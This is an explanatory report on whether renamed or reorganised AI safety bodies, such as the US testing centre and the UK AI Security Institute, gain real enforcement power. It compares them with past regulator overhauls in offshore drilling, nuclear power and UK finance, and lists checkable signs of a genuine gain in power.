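# Do renamed or restructured AI safety bodies gain real enforcement power?

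## What are AI safety bodies, and what counts as enforcement power?

An AI safety body is any agency, institute, office, committee or board whose job is to assess or limit the risks of advanced AI. Governments began setting them up in November 2023, when the United Kingdom and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute. Within a year, *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) counted seven jurisdictions with such an institute or something close to it. The British institute has since changed its name once and the American one twice, and AI companies have set up and reorganised their own safety committees.

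On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". By mid-October the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had been renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute, puts no obligation on private parties and carries no penalty. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still describes the unit's dealings with developers as "voluntary agreements". Developers can therefore refuse testing, as they could before the name change.

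The unit lacks enforcement power, the legal ability to make an unwilling company hand over information, change a product, stop, or pay a penalty. While companies cooperate, as the leading American developers mostly have with government testers, a body without legal power can look much like one with plenty of it.

### Three kinds of body

The first AI safety institutes were government bodies set up to test AI models. The best known is the UK's AI Security Institute, which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Its staff run evaluations, which test what a model can do, such as whether it can help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Araujo and colleagues list "no regulatory powers" among the basic characteristics of the British, American and Japanese institutes. These bodies do research, help write standards, and connect governments with companies and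 with one another. They need companies to give them access to models, and some critics have worried that such closeness could affect their impartiality.

Regulators acting under a statute differ from testing institutes, even where their daily work looks similar. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. It has a safety unit, is interested in evaluations and joins the same international meetings as the testing institutes, but Araujo and colleagues treated it separately because it also regulates. The strongest mandate in their comparison therefore belonged to a body without "safety" in its title.

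Companies also have internal boards and committees. In 2024 OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee of its board of directors. In September 2026 six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The accord calls on every company that trains and deploys frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) to have an independent board committee. The committee would receive reports from the company's own control teams and from outside auditors, and make sure the problems they find get fixed. Such a committee may well be able to delay a release if its charter allows it, but the company it oversees writes that charter.

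A safety framework differs from these committees because it is a document, a company's written rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples. A framework has no staff and cannot investigate anything, so its effect depends on who applies it and who may rewrite it. Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025 in ways that outside observers described as a weakening. Rost (2026), comparing six ways of governing AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, observed that no external body could object, demand a justification or impose a consequence. *Beyond Training* (2026) adds that self-regulation can bind only the companies that join, so it cannot reach a provider that stays out or somebody who modifies a model whose weights are openly available.

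Bodies without enforcement power are common. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models). Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and almost every evaluation body lacked the power to act on what it found. The paper is a working draft and leaves out the United States and China, but its findings are a reason not to assume that a country with an AI institute has a body that can enforce AI rules.

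### The steps of power

The powers of an AI safety body fall into a rough order:

1. Advise.
2. Test by agreement.
3. Compel information.
4. Order a correction.
5. Block or withdraw a product.
6. Fine.

The way to tell the steps apart is to ask what happens when a company refuses.

Advice is the easiest for a developer to refuse. CAISSI has issued guidance, which NIST presents as "key practices", on preparing for and responding to incidents while training and evaluating AI systems. A developer that ignores it breaks no rule. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, written before the latest renaming, said that neither the companies nor the rest of the federal government had any legal duty to listen to the centre.

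Testing by agreement gives the government more, because its staff see a model before the public does. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the US centre this early access, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their existing agreements. By then the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. If a company refuses, the testing doesn't happen, and outsiders may never learn of the refusal. Rost points out that no mechanism requires anyone to tell Parliament or the public if a developer declines to give the UK institute early access.

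Compelling companies to provide information is the first step that involves the law. In January 2024 the Biden administration was preparing to make AI companies report their safety tests under the Defense Production Act, a statute that gives the president powers over industry for national defence (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). California's SB 53 currently requires developers of frontier models to report certain incidents. A company that refuses such a demand is breaking the law, and the consequences depend on the penalty attached. But an authority with only this power can learn that a model is dangerous and have no means of keeping it off the market. SB 53, for example, gives no authority over deployment.

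A regulator that can order a correction can require a change to the product itself. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices that contain AI, can make a manufacturer change a device's labelling. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), the AI Office and the national market surveillance authorities can require a provider to fix a breach under the EU's AI Act. If the provider does nothing, the authority can take a harsher measure.

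Blocking takes two forms. Some products need permission before anyone may sell them, so the company has to wait for the regulator's decision. Medical devices that need FDA authorisation work this way. Other products are already on sale, and the authority has to act to remove them. The AI Act's powers to restrict, withdraw or recall a system or model are largely of this second form. A company's refusal to comply matters less here because, as *Regulating AI Agents* notes, the authority can in some circumstances ask third parties to restrict access to the interfaces through which other software reaches the AI system.

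A government can have the power to stop a model even when its AI safety body does not. In 2026 the US government used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The decision formally came from the Commerce Department, which contains the testing centre. The centre seems to have tested one of the models only days before it went offline, but according to Transformer, those evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

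Fines come last in the list, but in a sense they also support the other steps, because a demand for documents with no penalty attached is close to a voluntary request. A fine alone doesn't take a product off the market, so a company can pay it and keep selling.

Voluntary commitments can have legal consequences, which complicates the distinction between voluntary and binding. A company that signs a commitment and then breaks it may face a claim for unfair or deceptive practices or, if its shares trade publicly and the misstatement is material, action by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Arnold & Porter raise both possibilities for the White House accord, and add that voluntary standards can over time shape what courts and insurers regard as reasonable care. But consumer-protection and securities authorities already had these powers over broken promises and misleading statements before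 the accord, and no AI safety body gained any power from them.

### Five things a reform can change

An announcement of a "new" or "strengthened" body usually combines several of five main kinds of change: name, mandate, place in the hierarchy, powers and capacity. Any one of these can change without the others.

The simplest change is a new name. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reported that the US centre's main role appeared to remain "more or less the same" when it got its second name in June 2025. A body's mandate, the set of problems it works on, can also change. The UK institute's mandate narrowed towards national security in early 2025, and Rost notes that bias, discrimination and wider social harms fell outside it. This mattered to people who cared about those subjects, but it did not affect what the institute could demand of a company.

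The effect of a body's place in the hierarchy is harder to judge. In October 2026 the Trump administration was planning to move three senior officials of the US centre to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. Critics of closer White House control fear it could lead to altered or muted findings. Others expect it to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Both could be right. Being nearer to the president may help officials persuade a company, but it gives them no legal right to see a model.

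A body's powers are the steps described above, and its capacity is the money, staff, expertise and technical access it needs to take them. The US centre's annual allocation is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget by the Associated Press's count. The larger budget buys better tests, but neither body can compel a developer to do anything. Capacity can also fall while powers stay the same. The FDA has kept its power to recall devices, but it has lost roughly 15 percent of its workforce, which raises doubts about how well it can review new ones.

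A nominal change is a change of name, place in the hierarchy or wording that leaves a body's powers, resources and independence as they were. A substantive change adds or removes powers, resources, independence or binding duties, so it need not involve enforcement power. For example, H.R. 9363, a bill before Congress, would write the US centre into law and give it $20 million a year, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. This change would be substantive because it would double the centre's regular funding and make it harder to abolish, but the centre would still do much the same voluntary work as before.

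### Paper, practice and permanence

A body's formal power is what the law or a charter allows it to do, while its power in use is what it has done with that authority. The two can differ widely, particularly in a new regime. By early 2025, only three of the EU's 27 member states had designated both of the national authorities that the AI Act requires, so in most member states no one could exercise some of the Act's powers. Older regimes have this gap too. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors can establish that a state is breaking its nuclear commitments, but Rost cites Iran as a case where the consequences took decades to follow.

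A power to fine can affect companies even if the regulator never uses it, because they may comply to avoid being fined. A record with no fines is therefore ambiguous, and interpreting it requires other evidence, such as orders, inspections, or products that changed after a regulator asked.

Safety bodies can also have influence without formal power. Transformer reported that the safety documents OpenAI and Anthropic published for some of their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that the US centre found. The UK institute's work was useful and probably made the models safer, but it lasted only as long as the companies wanted it, so it doesn't count as enforcement power here.

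A body has statutory footing when legislation establishes it and sets its duties, so that a minister or president cannot change them alone. Neither the UK institute nor the US centre has this footing. Ministers created the UK institute and could rename it and narrow its scope without a vote. Statutory footing protects the powers a body already has but does not by itself add new ones, so a purely advisory office written into law is difficult to close but remains advisory.

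Reforms can also take power away. The federal reporting duty of 2024 rested on an executive order by President Biden, and President Trump removed that basis by repealing the order, which required no change to any statute. The Hindustan Times article *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that administration officials told the US centre in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments of models. The halt may not have been total, since NIST's page lists an assessment of a Chinese model published in the middle of that month. Publishing assessments was the centre's only way to put public pressure on a developer, although it is not enforcement power. The centre lost much of that ability without a change of name.

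The question is therefore how a body's powers differ before and after the change. A small office that wins the right to demand test results has gained power even if it remains weak, while a powerful regulator that gets only a new title has gained none. The starting date can also determine the answer. The US centre had no power to compel companies in the spring of 2026 and still had none in the autumn. But the federal government has less power to make AI companies disclose their safety tests than it had in early 2024, when the reporting duty was about to begin.

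## Did renaming or splitting regulators in other fields give them more power?

Some reorganisations of regulators in other fields predate AI safety institutes by long enough to be judged by their results. The United States renamed its offshore drilling regulator and then split it in two after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, but the reorganisation gave it no new legal powers. The US nuclear regulator gained a few new powers when Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Britain's financial regulator gained several important ones when Parliament replaced the Financial Services Authority in 2013.

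### Why leaders reorganise without adding power

The best-known explanation comes from sociology. Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* that organisations often adopt a formal structure because outsiders expect it, whether or not it helps with the work. A formal structure is the organisation's blueprint, which lists its offices, departments, positions and programmes, and the goals that connect them. People have settled ideas about what a respectable organisation should contain, such as a personnel department or a safety office. Meyer and Rowan called these ideas "myths" because people accept them without checking whether they work.

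Meyer and Rowan argued that an organisation that adopts the expected structure looks responsible, so funders, courts and the public are readier to support it, while one that leaves it out risks looking negligent. Their examples include company safety departments and No Smoking signs, which protect a business from blame "regardless of their enforcement". They also put great weight on names, writing that "affixing the right labels to activities can change them into valuable services".

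The structure an organisation is expected to have may not suit its work, and close inspection would reveal this. Organisations therefore tend to let what they do in practice diverge from their official structure, which the paper calls decoupling. Managers keep the organisation chart intact and leave staff to sort out problems informally. They state goals vaguely and avoid collecting data on results. Hospitals, for example, try to ignore information about cure rates. Outside overseers often go along with this, because accepting an organisation's credentials at face value is less disruptive than inspecting it.

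Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling mainly where outsiders find it hard to judge the output, as with schools. Safety regulation seems similar, since nobody can count the accidents an inspector prevented. A minister under pressure after a disaster can announce a new agency within weeks, while better inspections take years and voters may never notice them.

But the paper presented a theory with illustrations. It proposed studies that might test the argument but reported none. It also took no position on whether decoupled organisations do worse overall, because staff who believe in the official structure may work hard to make it real. A reform that begins for show could therefore still improve things later.

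March and Olson (1983), in *Organizing Political Life*, came closer to testing this. They studied the political history of twelve attempts at comprehensive reorganisation of American government, which *James G. March and management history* dates to between 1904 and 1980. The attempts did not seem to have a major effect on administrative costs, efficiency or control. They frustrated presidents, but politicians kept returning to the idea.

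March and Olsen explain this partly by attention. The short-run results of a reorganisation depend heavily on what else is occupying the people involved, and a president who starts one soon has other problems to deal with. They also explain it partly by ritual, since announcing a reorganisation can affirm beliefs about how government works even if little changes afterwards. They did allow for a slower effect, in which repeated attempts gradually alter how people understand an institution.

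A sample of twelve is much better than one famous case, but the study covered only comprehensive overhauls, a small fraction of administrative changes. It also assessed them on cost, efficiency and control, and a regulator could gain the power to fine companies without any of these improving. The result is a good reason to be sceptical of grand reorganisations, but it doesn't show how likely a particular regulator is to gain power from one.

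### The argument that structure matters

Other researchers think this scepticism goes too far, because an agency's structure determines which goals compete inside it. An office that both earns money from oil companies and polices them has a reason to be lenient. A separate enforcement office may make different decisions with the same legal powers.

*Structuring Regulators* (Carrigan and Poole, 2015) reviews the research on this question. It distinguishes an agency's position relative to politicians, including who can dismiss its head and who controls its budget, from the range of tasks the agency performs. When an agency has a mixture of tasks, staff can be unsure which aim comes first, which makes the agency harder to manage and can reduce effort. But a combined agency can share information more easily and avoids running two administrations. The review concludes that structure affects a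 regulator's performance but doesn't fully determine it, and that good management can offset some of the faults of a bad design.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, illustrates the trade-off. *Structured to Fail?* (Carrigan, 2012) describes how Congress debated in 2010 whether the Fed should keep supervising banks as well as setting monetary policy. Critics said the Fed paid too little attention to supervision and might set interest rates in a way that protected the struggling banks it oversaw. Defenders replied that supervising banks gave the Fed data it needed for monetary policy. Congress left bank supervision with the Fed and created a vice chairman position to give the work more prominence.

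Carrigan also tested the common belief that mixed missions cause trouble, using performance scores for a broad set of US federal agencies. The results supported it: regulators with significant other duties did worse at meeting their goals than agencies without that combination. But he argued that splitting an agency can make matters worse, since tasks with conflicting goals may need close coordination. An inspector checking a rig, for instance, may need to know what the official who approved the drilling plan was told.

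He compares different agencies, which is weaker evidence than tracking the same agency before and after a split. Agencies with several duties might do badly partly because legislators give them the harder jobs. He therefore added a detailed study of one agency, the US offshore drilling regulator.

### The Minerals Management Service

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982. MMS leased seabed to oil companies, collected the money they owed the government, and enforced safety rules on the rigs. Its reputation was already poor before the spill. According to AP's *Trump administration to rejoin offshore drilling agencies* (2026), the department's inspector general reported in 2008 that employees had accepted gifts, steered contracts to favoured clients, and had sex and used drugs with staff of companies they regulated.

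In April 2010 an explosion destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig that BP was leasing in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and nearly five million barrels of oil escaped over the next three months. About a month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the break-up of the Minerals Management Service. He said it had "three distinct" and conflicting missions, as quoted in The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011).

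In June 2010 Salazar issued a second order renaming the service the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement. Revenue collection moved to a separate office that October. On 1 October 2011 the department divided what was left into two bureaus, according to *Oil and Gas Management* (2012) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Bureau of Ocean Energy Management reviews companies' exploration and development plans, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement reviews drilling permits and inspects rigs.

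None of these steps created a new legal power. The Outer Continental Shelf Lands Act gives the Secretary of the Interior the authority to inspect rigs, suspend drilling and impose fines. A secretary can delegate that authority to one bureau or to three, but only Congress can expand it. The department was also able to act without the split. It suspended deepwater drilling and brought in stricter rules on well design in the months after the spill, while the reorganisation was still under way.

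The maximum fine, for example, stayed the same apart from inflation. At the time of the spill it was $35,000 a day for each violation, while BP was paying roughly half a million dollars a day to rent the Deepwater Horizon. In 2011 the maximum rose to $40,000 to adjust for inflation.

The regulator's capacity did change. A review board that Salazar appointed reported in September 2010 that the Gulf region had 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities. Congress later provided more money, partly through higher inspection fees on operators, and the number of inspectors grew. The safety bureau also became more independent of the people who sold leases. The Interior Department called the two bureaus "independent", but both remained inside the department and answered to the same secretary.

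Auditors were slow to see an improvement. GAO (2011) warned that the reorganisation would take time and resources and might create new problems. The following year, it noted that the two bureaus' work was so closely connected that they needed written agreements on who did what. A little over four years after the split, GAO's *Oil and Gas Management* (2016) found that the safety bureau was still investigating incidents under policies and procedures from before the spill. By then the bureau was partway through another restructuring meant to fix this, but had made limited progress.

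The bureau also had trouble with inspections. In 2012 it began developing a system to find the riskiest production facilities and give them extra checks. It stopped the pilot in 2016 because of several problems, including unclear inspection protocols and doubts about whether its risk model was useful. Bureau officials told GAO that headquarters had not made good use of experienced regional staff's knowledge, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GAO report finds BSEE leaders relied more on consultants than staff*. In February 2017 GAO added the restructuring of offshore oversight to its High-Risk List of federal programmes in serious need of attention.

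The bureau eventually got off that part of the list. 10/12 Industry Report's *GAO cites BSEE improvements under Angelle* reports that the auditors later found it had met all their criteria on restructuring, after its director ran a programme of more than 180 actions. This fits the view in Carrigan and Poole that management matters as well as structure. However, the criteria measure how well an agency carries out its reforms, so meeting them doesn't prove that rigs became safer.

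Twelve years after the split, the bureau still seldom used its formal powers to penalize companies that ignored its deadlines for dismantling old wells and platforms. GAO's *Offshore Oil and Gas* (2024) found that the bureau's citations and orders to comply were "essentially warnings". The bureau rarely followed them with fines, and a fine could take years.

Carrigan gives reasons to doubt that mixed missions were the main cause of the service's failings. The service had revenue staff in Colorado and offshore staff in Louisiana, so distance already kept the two groups somewhat apart. He also followed the service's budgets and its appearances before Congress from the 1980s to 2009, and argued that pressure from politicians and the public helped set its priorities. Splitting the service doesn't remove that pressure, because both new bureaus will still face it if Congress and the president want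 more drilling.

The Trump administration has since reversed the split. It announced in April 2026 that it would reunite the two bureaus, and *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum signed the order on 10 July, creating a Marine Minerals Administration. The reversal needed only the secretary's signature because the split had been made the same way. The order leaves the revenue office separate, as the Interior Department specified, so it does not fully restore the 2010 structure.

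Commenting on the merger, the trade association for offshore developers told AP that having two overlapping agencies causes inconsistencies and delays. Senior Democrats in Congress asked for an investigation, arguing that the merger could weaken oversight (Northey and Stevenson, *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization*, 2026). The Interior Department says all existing protections will stay in place (*Department of the Interior Begins Transition to Marine Minerals Administration*, 2026).

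That may well be true of the written rules, but it leaves out the agency's resources. The Interior Department (2026) proposed $286.7 million for the merged agency's account in 2027. Energy Central's *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge* reports that staff and funding are due to be cut while the agency takes on a large expansion of oil leasing and the country's first offshore mining industry.

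### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict of missions, but Congress dealt with it by statute. From 1954 the commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated it. Critics complained for years that it put promotion ahead of regulation. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission. Research and promotion went to a new energy research agency, which later became part of the Department of Energy. Regulation went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975.

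The NRC was a powerful regulator from its first day, but it inherited most of that power. The Act transferred to it all of the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing and related regulatory functions. Under both agencies, a company needed permission to build a reactor and again to run it, and the regulator could inspect a plant, order changes, suspend or revoke a licence, and impose fines.

The Act also gave the NRC a narrower power to license certain government-owned demonstration reactors and radioactive waste stores, which the old commission had been able to run without a licence. Company directors and responsible officers now had to report serious safety defects, and faced a fine if they knowingly failed to do so. This duty covered component suppliers as well as plant operators, so it really did increase the power to compel information.

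The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inherited its powers and most of its roughly two thousand initial staff from the regulatory side of the Atomic Energy Commission. It kept applying the rules those staff had written. The important difference was that its commissioners no longer had a duty to promote the nuclear industry.

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The old commission had approved its construction in 1969, and the NRC had licensed it to operate in 1978. President Carter appointed a commission of inquiry, chaired by John Kemeny. That October, it reported evidence that the old promotional outlook still influenced the NRC's regulatory practice more than four years after the split.

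The inquiry specifically criticised how the NRC used its authority. The regulator had concentrated on large equipment failures and paid too little attention to smaller faults and to how operators would respond to them. In 1977 a similar sequence of events at a plant in Ohio had caused no serious damage, but the lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The inquiry concluded that the NRC, with the organisation, staff and attitudes it then had, could not ensure an acceptable level of safety.

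Kemeny's group recommended another reorganisation, with a single administrator in place of the five commissioners. In 1980 Carter kept the five but gave their chairman more authority. Congress did more to strengthen enforcement that year, without changing the NRC's name or structure, by raising the limit on fines from $5,000 to $100,000 per violation and removing a cap of $25,000 in total for any thirty days. The old limits had held the fine for the plant's operator to $155,000, a small sum for such an accident.

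The inquiry showed that legally separating promotion from safety had not yet led regulators to think differently, but four years is a short time to change the habits of a large technical staff. An undivided Atomic Energy Commission might have done worse, though an inquiry into one accident can't show that. The separation has, however, lasted much longer than the one at the Interior Department. The NRC still exists after more than fifty years because abolishing it would take another act of Congress.

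### The Financial Services Authority

Britain is the one case in which a regulator gained new powers along with a new name. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) supervised banks, insurers and financial markets, and politicians blamed it for failing to foresee the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. The Financial Services Act 2012 split up its work from 1 April 2013. A new Prudential Regulation Authority within the Bank of England took over the job of making sure banks and insurers were financially sound. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) kept the job of policing how firms treat customers and markets.

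Legally, the FCA is the same company as the FSA, which a clause in the Act renamed. Read alone, that clause suggests the change was nominal.

Other clauses of the same Act gave the renamed body new powers. It could ban or restrict a financial product for up to twelve months without the usual public consultation. It could order a firm to withdraw a misleading advertisement and publish the order. It could announce disciplinary proceedings against a firm when they began, rather than at a later stage. It also gained some authority over parent companies it didn't regulate. Most of these powers were for ordering corrections or blocking products.

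The FCA has used the most important of these powers. In 2014 it temporarily restricted the sale to ordinary investors of a complex type of bank bond that can lose its value if the bank gets into trouble. In 2019 it permanently banned firms from selling ordinary investors binary options, which are close to bets on short-term price movements. These restrictions are useful evidence that the FCA's gain in power was real, because a regulator can be given a power and then leave it unused for years, as the offshore safety bureau has largely done with its power to fine.

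Fines tell a more confusing story. The FSA already had the power to impose fines of any size it considered appropriate, and the FCA inherited it. These are the totals for each calendar year from the regulators' own published lists:

| Year | Regulator | Total fines (£ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | FSA | 35 |
| 2010 | FSA | 89 |
| 2011 | FSA | 66 |
| 2012 | FSA | 312 |
| 2013 | FSA until 31 March, then FCA | 474 |
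| 2014 | FCA | 1,471 |
| 2015 | FCA | 905 |
| 2016 | FCA | 22 |
| 2017 | FCA | 230 |
| 2018 | FCA | 60 |
| 2019 | FCA | 392 |

The power to fine was the same in 2012, 2014 and 2016, but the choice of years changes how the new regulator compares with the old one. It looks almost five times as tough if 2012 is compared with 2014, whereas enforcement seems to have collapsed if 2012 is compared with 2016.

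A few very large cases account for most of the change in yearly fines. In November 2014 the FCA fined five banks a total of about £1.1 billion for failing to control misconduct in their foreign exchange trading. Without those fines, the 2014 total would have been about £356 million, not far above the total for 2012, the FSA's last full year. Large cases also raised the 2012 total, about £220 million of which came from fines on Barclays and UBS for manipulating LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate.

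The FSA's fines averaged about £126 million a year from 2009 to 2012, and the FCA's averaged about £513 million a year from 2014 to 2019. It is difficult to say how much of the increase, if any, is due to the reorganisation. The FSA had already adopted a tougher policy in March 2010, which tied fines more closely to a firm's revenue, and investigations often take years to produce a penalty, so some of the FCA's early fines resulted from decisions made before the renaming. The misconduct in the foreign exchange cases had begun in 2008.

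The resources changed less. Fees from financial firms paid for the FSA and now pay for both of its successors, and the FSA's staff moved to one or the other. The split was meant to give each regulator a narrower job, and it did, although many large banks then had to deal with two regulators.

The FCA's greater power and narrower job did not prevent a serious failure. London Capital & Finance, a company that sold high-risk bonds to the public, collapsed in January 2019 owing about £237 million to more than 11,000 bondholders. The government asked Dame Elizabeth Gloster, a former appeal court judge, to investigate the FCA's role. In December 2020 she reported that the FCA had not supervised the company effectively. The FCA had authorised the firm and could have intervened sooner, but its staff did not take repeated outside warnings seriously enough.

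### What the cases support

Regulators in these cases gained legal powers only when a legislature added them. Salazar's orders gave the offshore regulator no new powers, the 1974 Act gave the nuclear regulator a few, and the 2012 Act gave the British regulator several. The larger American nuclear fines of 1980 came without a new agency. The text of the law is therefore a better guide to a regulator's powers than its name, although a new name can accompany new powers, as the FCA's did in the 2012 Act.

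The splits also separated safety staff from colleagues whose job was to sell leases or promote reactors. This made the safety staff substantively more independent, a change that a list of legal powers would not show. Carrigan found some support for the idea behind the separation. But it worked slowly where it worked at all, and at the Interior Department a later secretary could undo it.

These cases are only partly comparable to AI, because all three regulators could already inspect companies, stop certain activities and impose fines, and those powers could be divided or passed on. The US and UK AI institutes have no such powers. If either were split or renamed, its successor would still depend on companies' agreement unless a legislature also gave it enforcement powers.

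Three chosen cases can't show what share of such reforms add power. All three are famous, and two followed disasters or crises that made drastic reform politically easier. Quiet renamings that changed nothing leave much less of a record, and so do small reforms that worked. The twelve reorganisations in March and Olson are a broader sample, but the study has no count of changes in legal powers. The three cases are therefore better for showing where to look for a gain in power than for predicting whether the next reform will bring one.

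## Which signs separate a real gain in power from a new name?

A reform that adds enforcement power leaves signs that an outsider can check, most of them in public documents. The table lists ten. Each needs checking both before and after the reform, because an announcement may accurately describe powers the body already had.

| Sign | What counts as a gain | Where an outsider finds it | How soon it shows | How it misleads |
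|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal instrument | A statute, or a binding rule made under one, replaces a promise or agreement | Official gazettes and statute databases | On publication | The powers may start years later, or wait for further rules |
| New power to compel | The body can demand, order or block something it could not before | The clauses on powers, next to the older text | On publication | "May request" looks like "may require", and the power may belong to a minister |
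| Whom the law binds | The companies that matter fall within the definitions | Definitions, thresholds and exemptions | On publication, or when the body names companies | Strong powers may apply to nobody |
| Penalties, and who imposes them | Refusal has a cost, and someone has authority to impose it | The penalty clauses and court rules | On publication, though a first case can take years | Headlines give the maximum fine, which few companies may ever pay |
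| Budget and staff | More money and staff for each company supervised, after inflation | Budget papers, annual reports and audits | One or two budget years | A minister may announce the same money twice, or count transferred staff as new |
| Technical access | Staff can examine models and internal records over a company's objection | Laws, access agreements and test reports | Months | The company may supply an early or limited version |
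| Appointment and removal of the head | A fixed term, with removal only for stated reasons | The founding law and appointment notices | The text at once, the practice after a change of government | A government can pick a loyalist or decline to renew a critic |
| Freedom to publish | The body can publish criticism without a minister's or company's approval | The law, access agreements and past reports | Months to years | Many harmless reports can hide the missing critical one |
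| Powers in use | Requests, orders and fines, especially against companies that resist | Registers of decisions, court records and annual reports | One to several years | Few fines may mean compliance or inaction |
| Changed conduct by companies | Companies delay, alter or withdraw products because of the body | Release records, safety documents and comparisons between countries | Months to years | The company may have planned the change anyway |

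The times are rough, since they vary by country and with how hard companies resist.

### The legal signs

The legal instrument is the document that creates the companies' duty and the body's authority. A statute is the most durable kind, but its commencement clause, which sets when each part takes effect, needs as much attention as the powers. Legislators sometimes start duties well before penalties, or leave essential details to rules that a minister has not yet written.

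Whether a body can compel a company often depends on the verb used to describe its powers. A body that "may request" documents relies on the company's goodwill, while one that "may require" them does not. But a mild word sometimes describes a binding power. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a US agency that would make "recommendations" about AI developers' security and safety procedures after an incident. Because the proposal would oblige all relevant developers to carry these out, the agency would in effect have the power to order corrections.

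The proposal also shows why definitions matter. Developers would have 24 hours to report an incident, which Ortega defines as any event that weakens a claim in the developer's "national security case", a document arguing, with evidence, that its system poses no unacceptable threat to national security. Because the developer writes the case, vague wording could leave it with little to report unless somebody checks the drafting. Ortega also limits the proposal to systems that the public can use. A company that used a dangerous model only internally would have no duty to report, although he notes that companies could also write national security cases for internal use.

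Other laws set their scope by the computing power used to train a model, a company's revenue or its number of users. An outsider can check the companies people expect such a law to cover against its thresholds and exemptions, and may find that a law that looks impressive binds only two companies or none at all.

Some bodies can impose fines themselves, while others have to persuade a prosecutor or a court to act. When a body depends on a prosecutor, the prosecutor's priorities matter as much as its own, so an outsider should find out how often that office takes such cases. Going through the courts can be slower, but it isn't necessarily weaker, because defying a judge is usually more serious than defying an agency.

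All four legal signs are necessary for enforcement power over a given company. A body has no authority without a binding instrument, and it cannot order a company to do anything without a power to compel. A company that falls outside the legal definitions can ignore both the instrument and the power. If there is no penalty for refusing an order, the body can do little more than ask. For a committee inside a company, the charter or bylaws take the place of a statute. The committee's power then depends on whether managers can release a model over its objection and on who can rewrite the charter.

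### Why adding up scores fails

The other six signs support enforcement or give evidence of it. Money, staff and technical access help a body use its powers well. A protected head and freedom to publish make it harder for politicians or companies to stop it from using those powers. Requests, orders, fines and changed conduct show whether the body used its powers and whether they had an effect.

A strong sign cannot make up for a missing one, so adding up scores for each sign would be misleading. For example, a large budget cannot replace the power to require access, because a company that may lawfully refuse can turn away five hundred testers as easily as five.

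A body with no regulatory powers could still score high on a well-known index of regulators' independence. *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (Gilardi, 2005) rates five aspects of a regulator's legal position: the status of its head, the status of its board members, its relationship with government and parliament, its financial and organisational autonomy, and its regulatory powers. Each aspect counts for a fifth of a score between 0 and 1, so a body with full marks on the first four and zero for regulatory powers would score 0.80. The highest score among the 106 regulators in the study was 0.83. The index is a reasonable measure of independence, which is what Gilardi built it for, but it would be misleading as a measure of enforcement power.

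Later research by Hanretty and Koop, *Shall the law set them free?*, treats the scope of an agency's powers separately from its independence. Selin (2013) used 50 structural features of 321 US federal agencies to estimate two dimensions of independence. An agency could score high on limits on who can be appointed and low on limits on political review of its policies, or the reverse.

Rost takes a similar approach to AI governance, with six separate ratings and no total. Meeting five of his requirements doesn't make up for failing the sixth. One of the six, accountability, has three parts: an outside forum must be able to see what the company does, make it justify itself, and impose consequences. He rates the US Food and Drug Administration as strong on accountability because all three work there. As Rost says, the ratings are one analyst's judgment. Others might disagree about borderline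 cases, but the separate ratings show which part they disagree about.

The same method suits a reform of an AI safety body. The legal signs work best as yes-or-no questions about one company and one power. If any answer is no, the body lacks that power over that company, whatever its budget. If every answer is yes, the supporting signs help predict whether the power will be useful. They matter because an agency with sweeping powers but no staff will probably never send a request.

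### Budget, staff and technical access

Governments usually announce budgets in cash, which can make a cut look like an increase. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | 10 million | 12 million |
| Budget at the earlier prices | 10 million | 11.43 million |
| Companies supervised | 4 | 8 |
| Money per company at the earlier prices | 2.5 million | 1.43 million |

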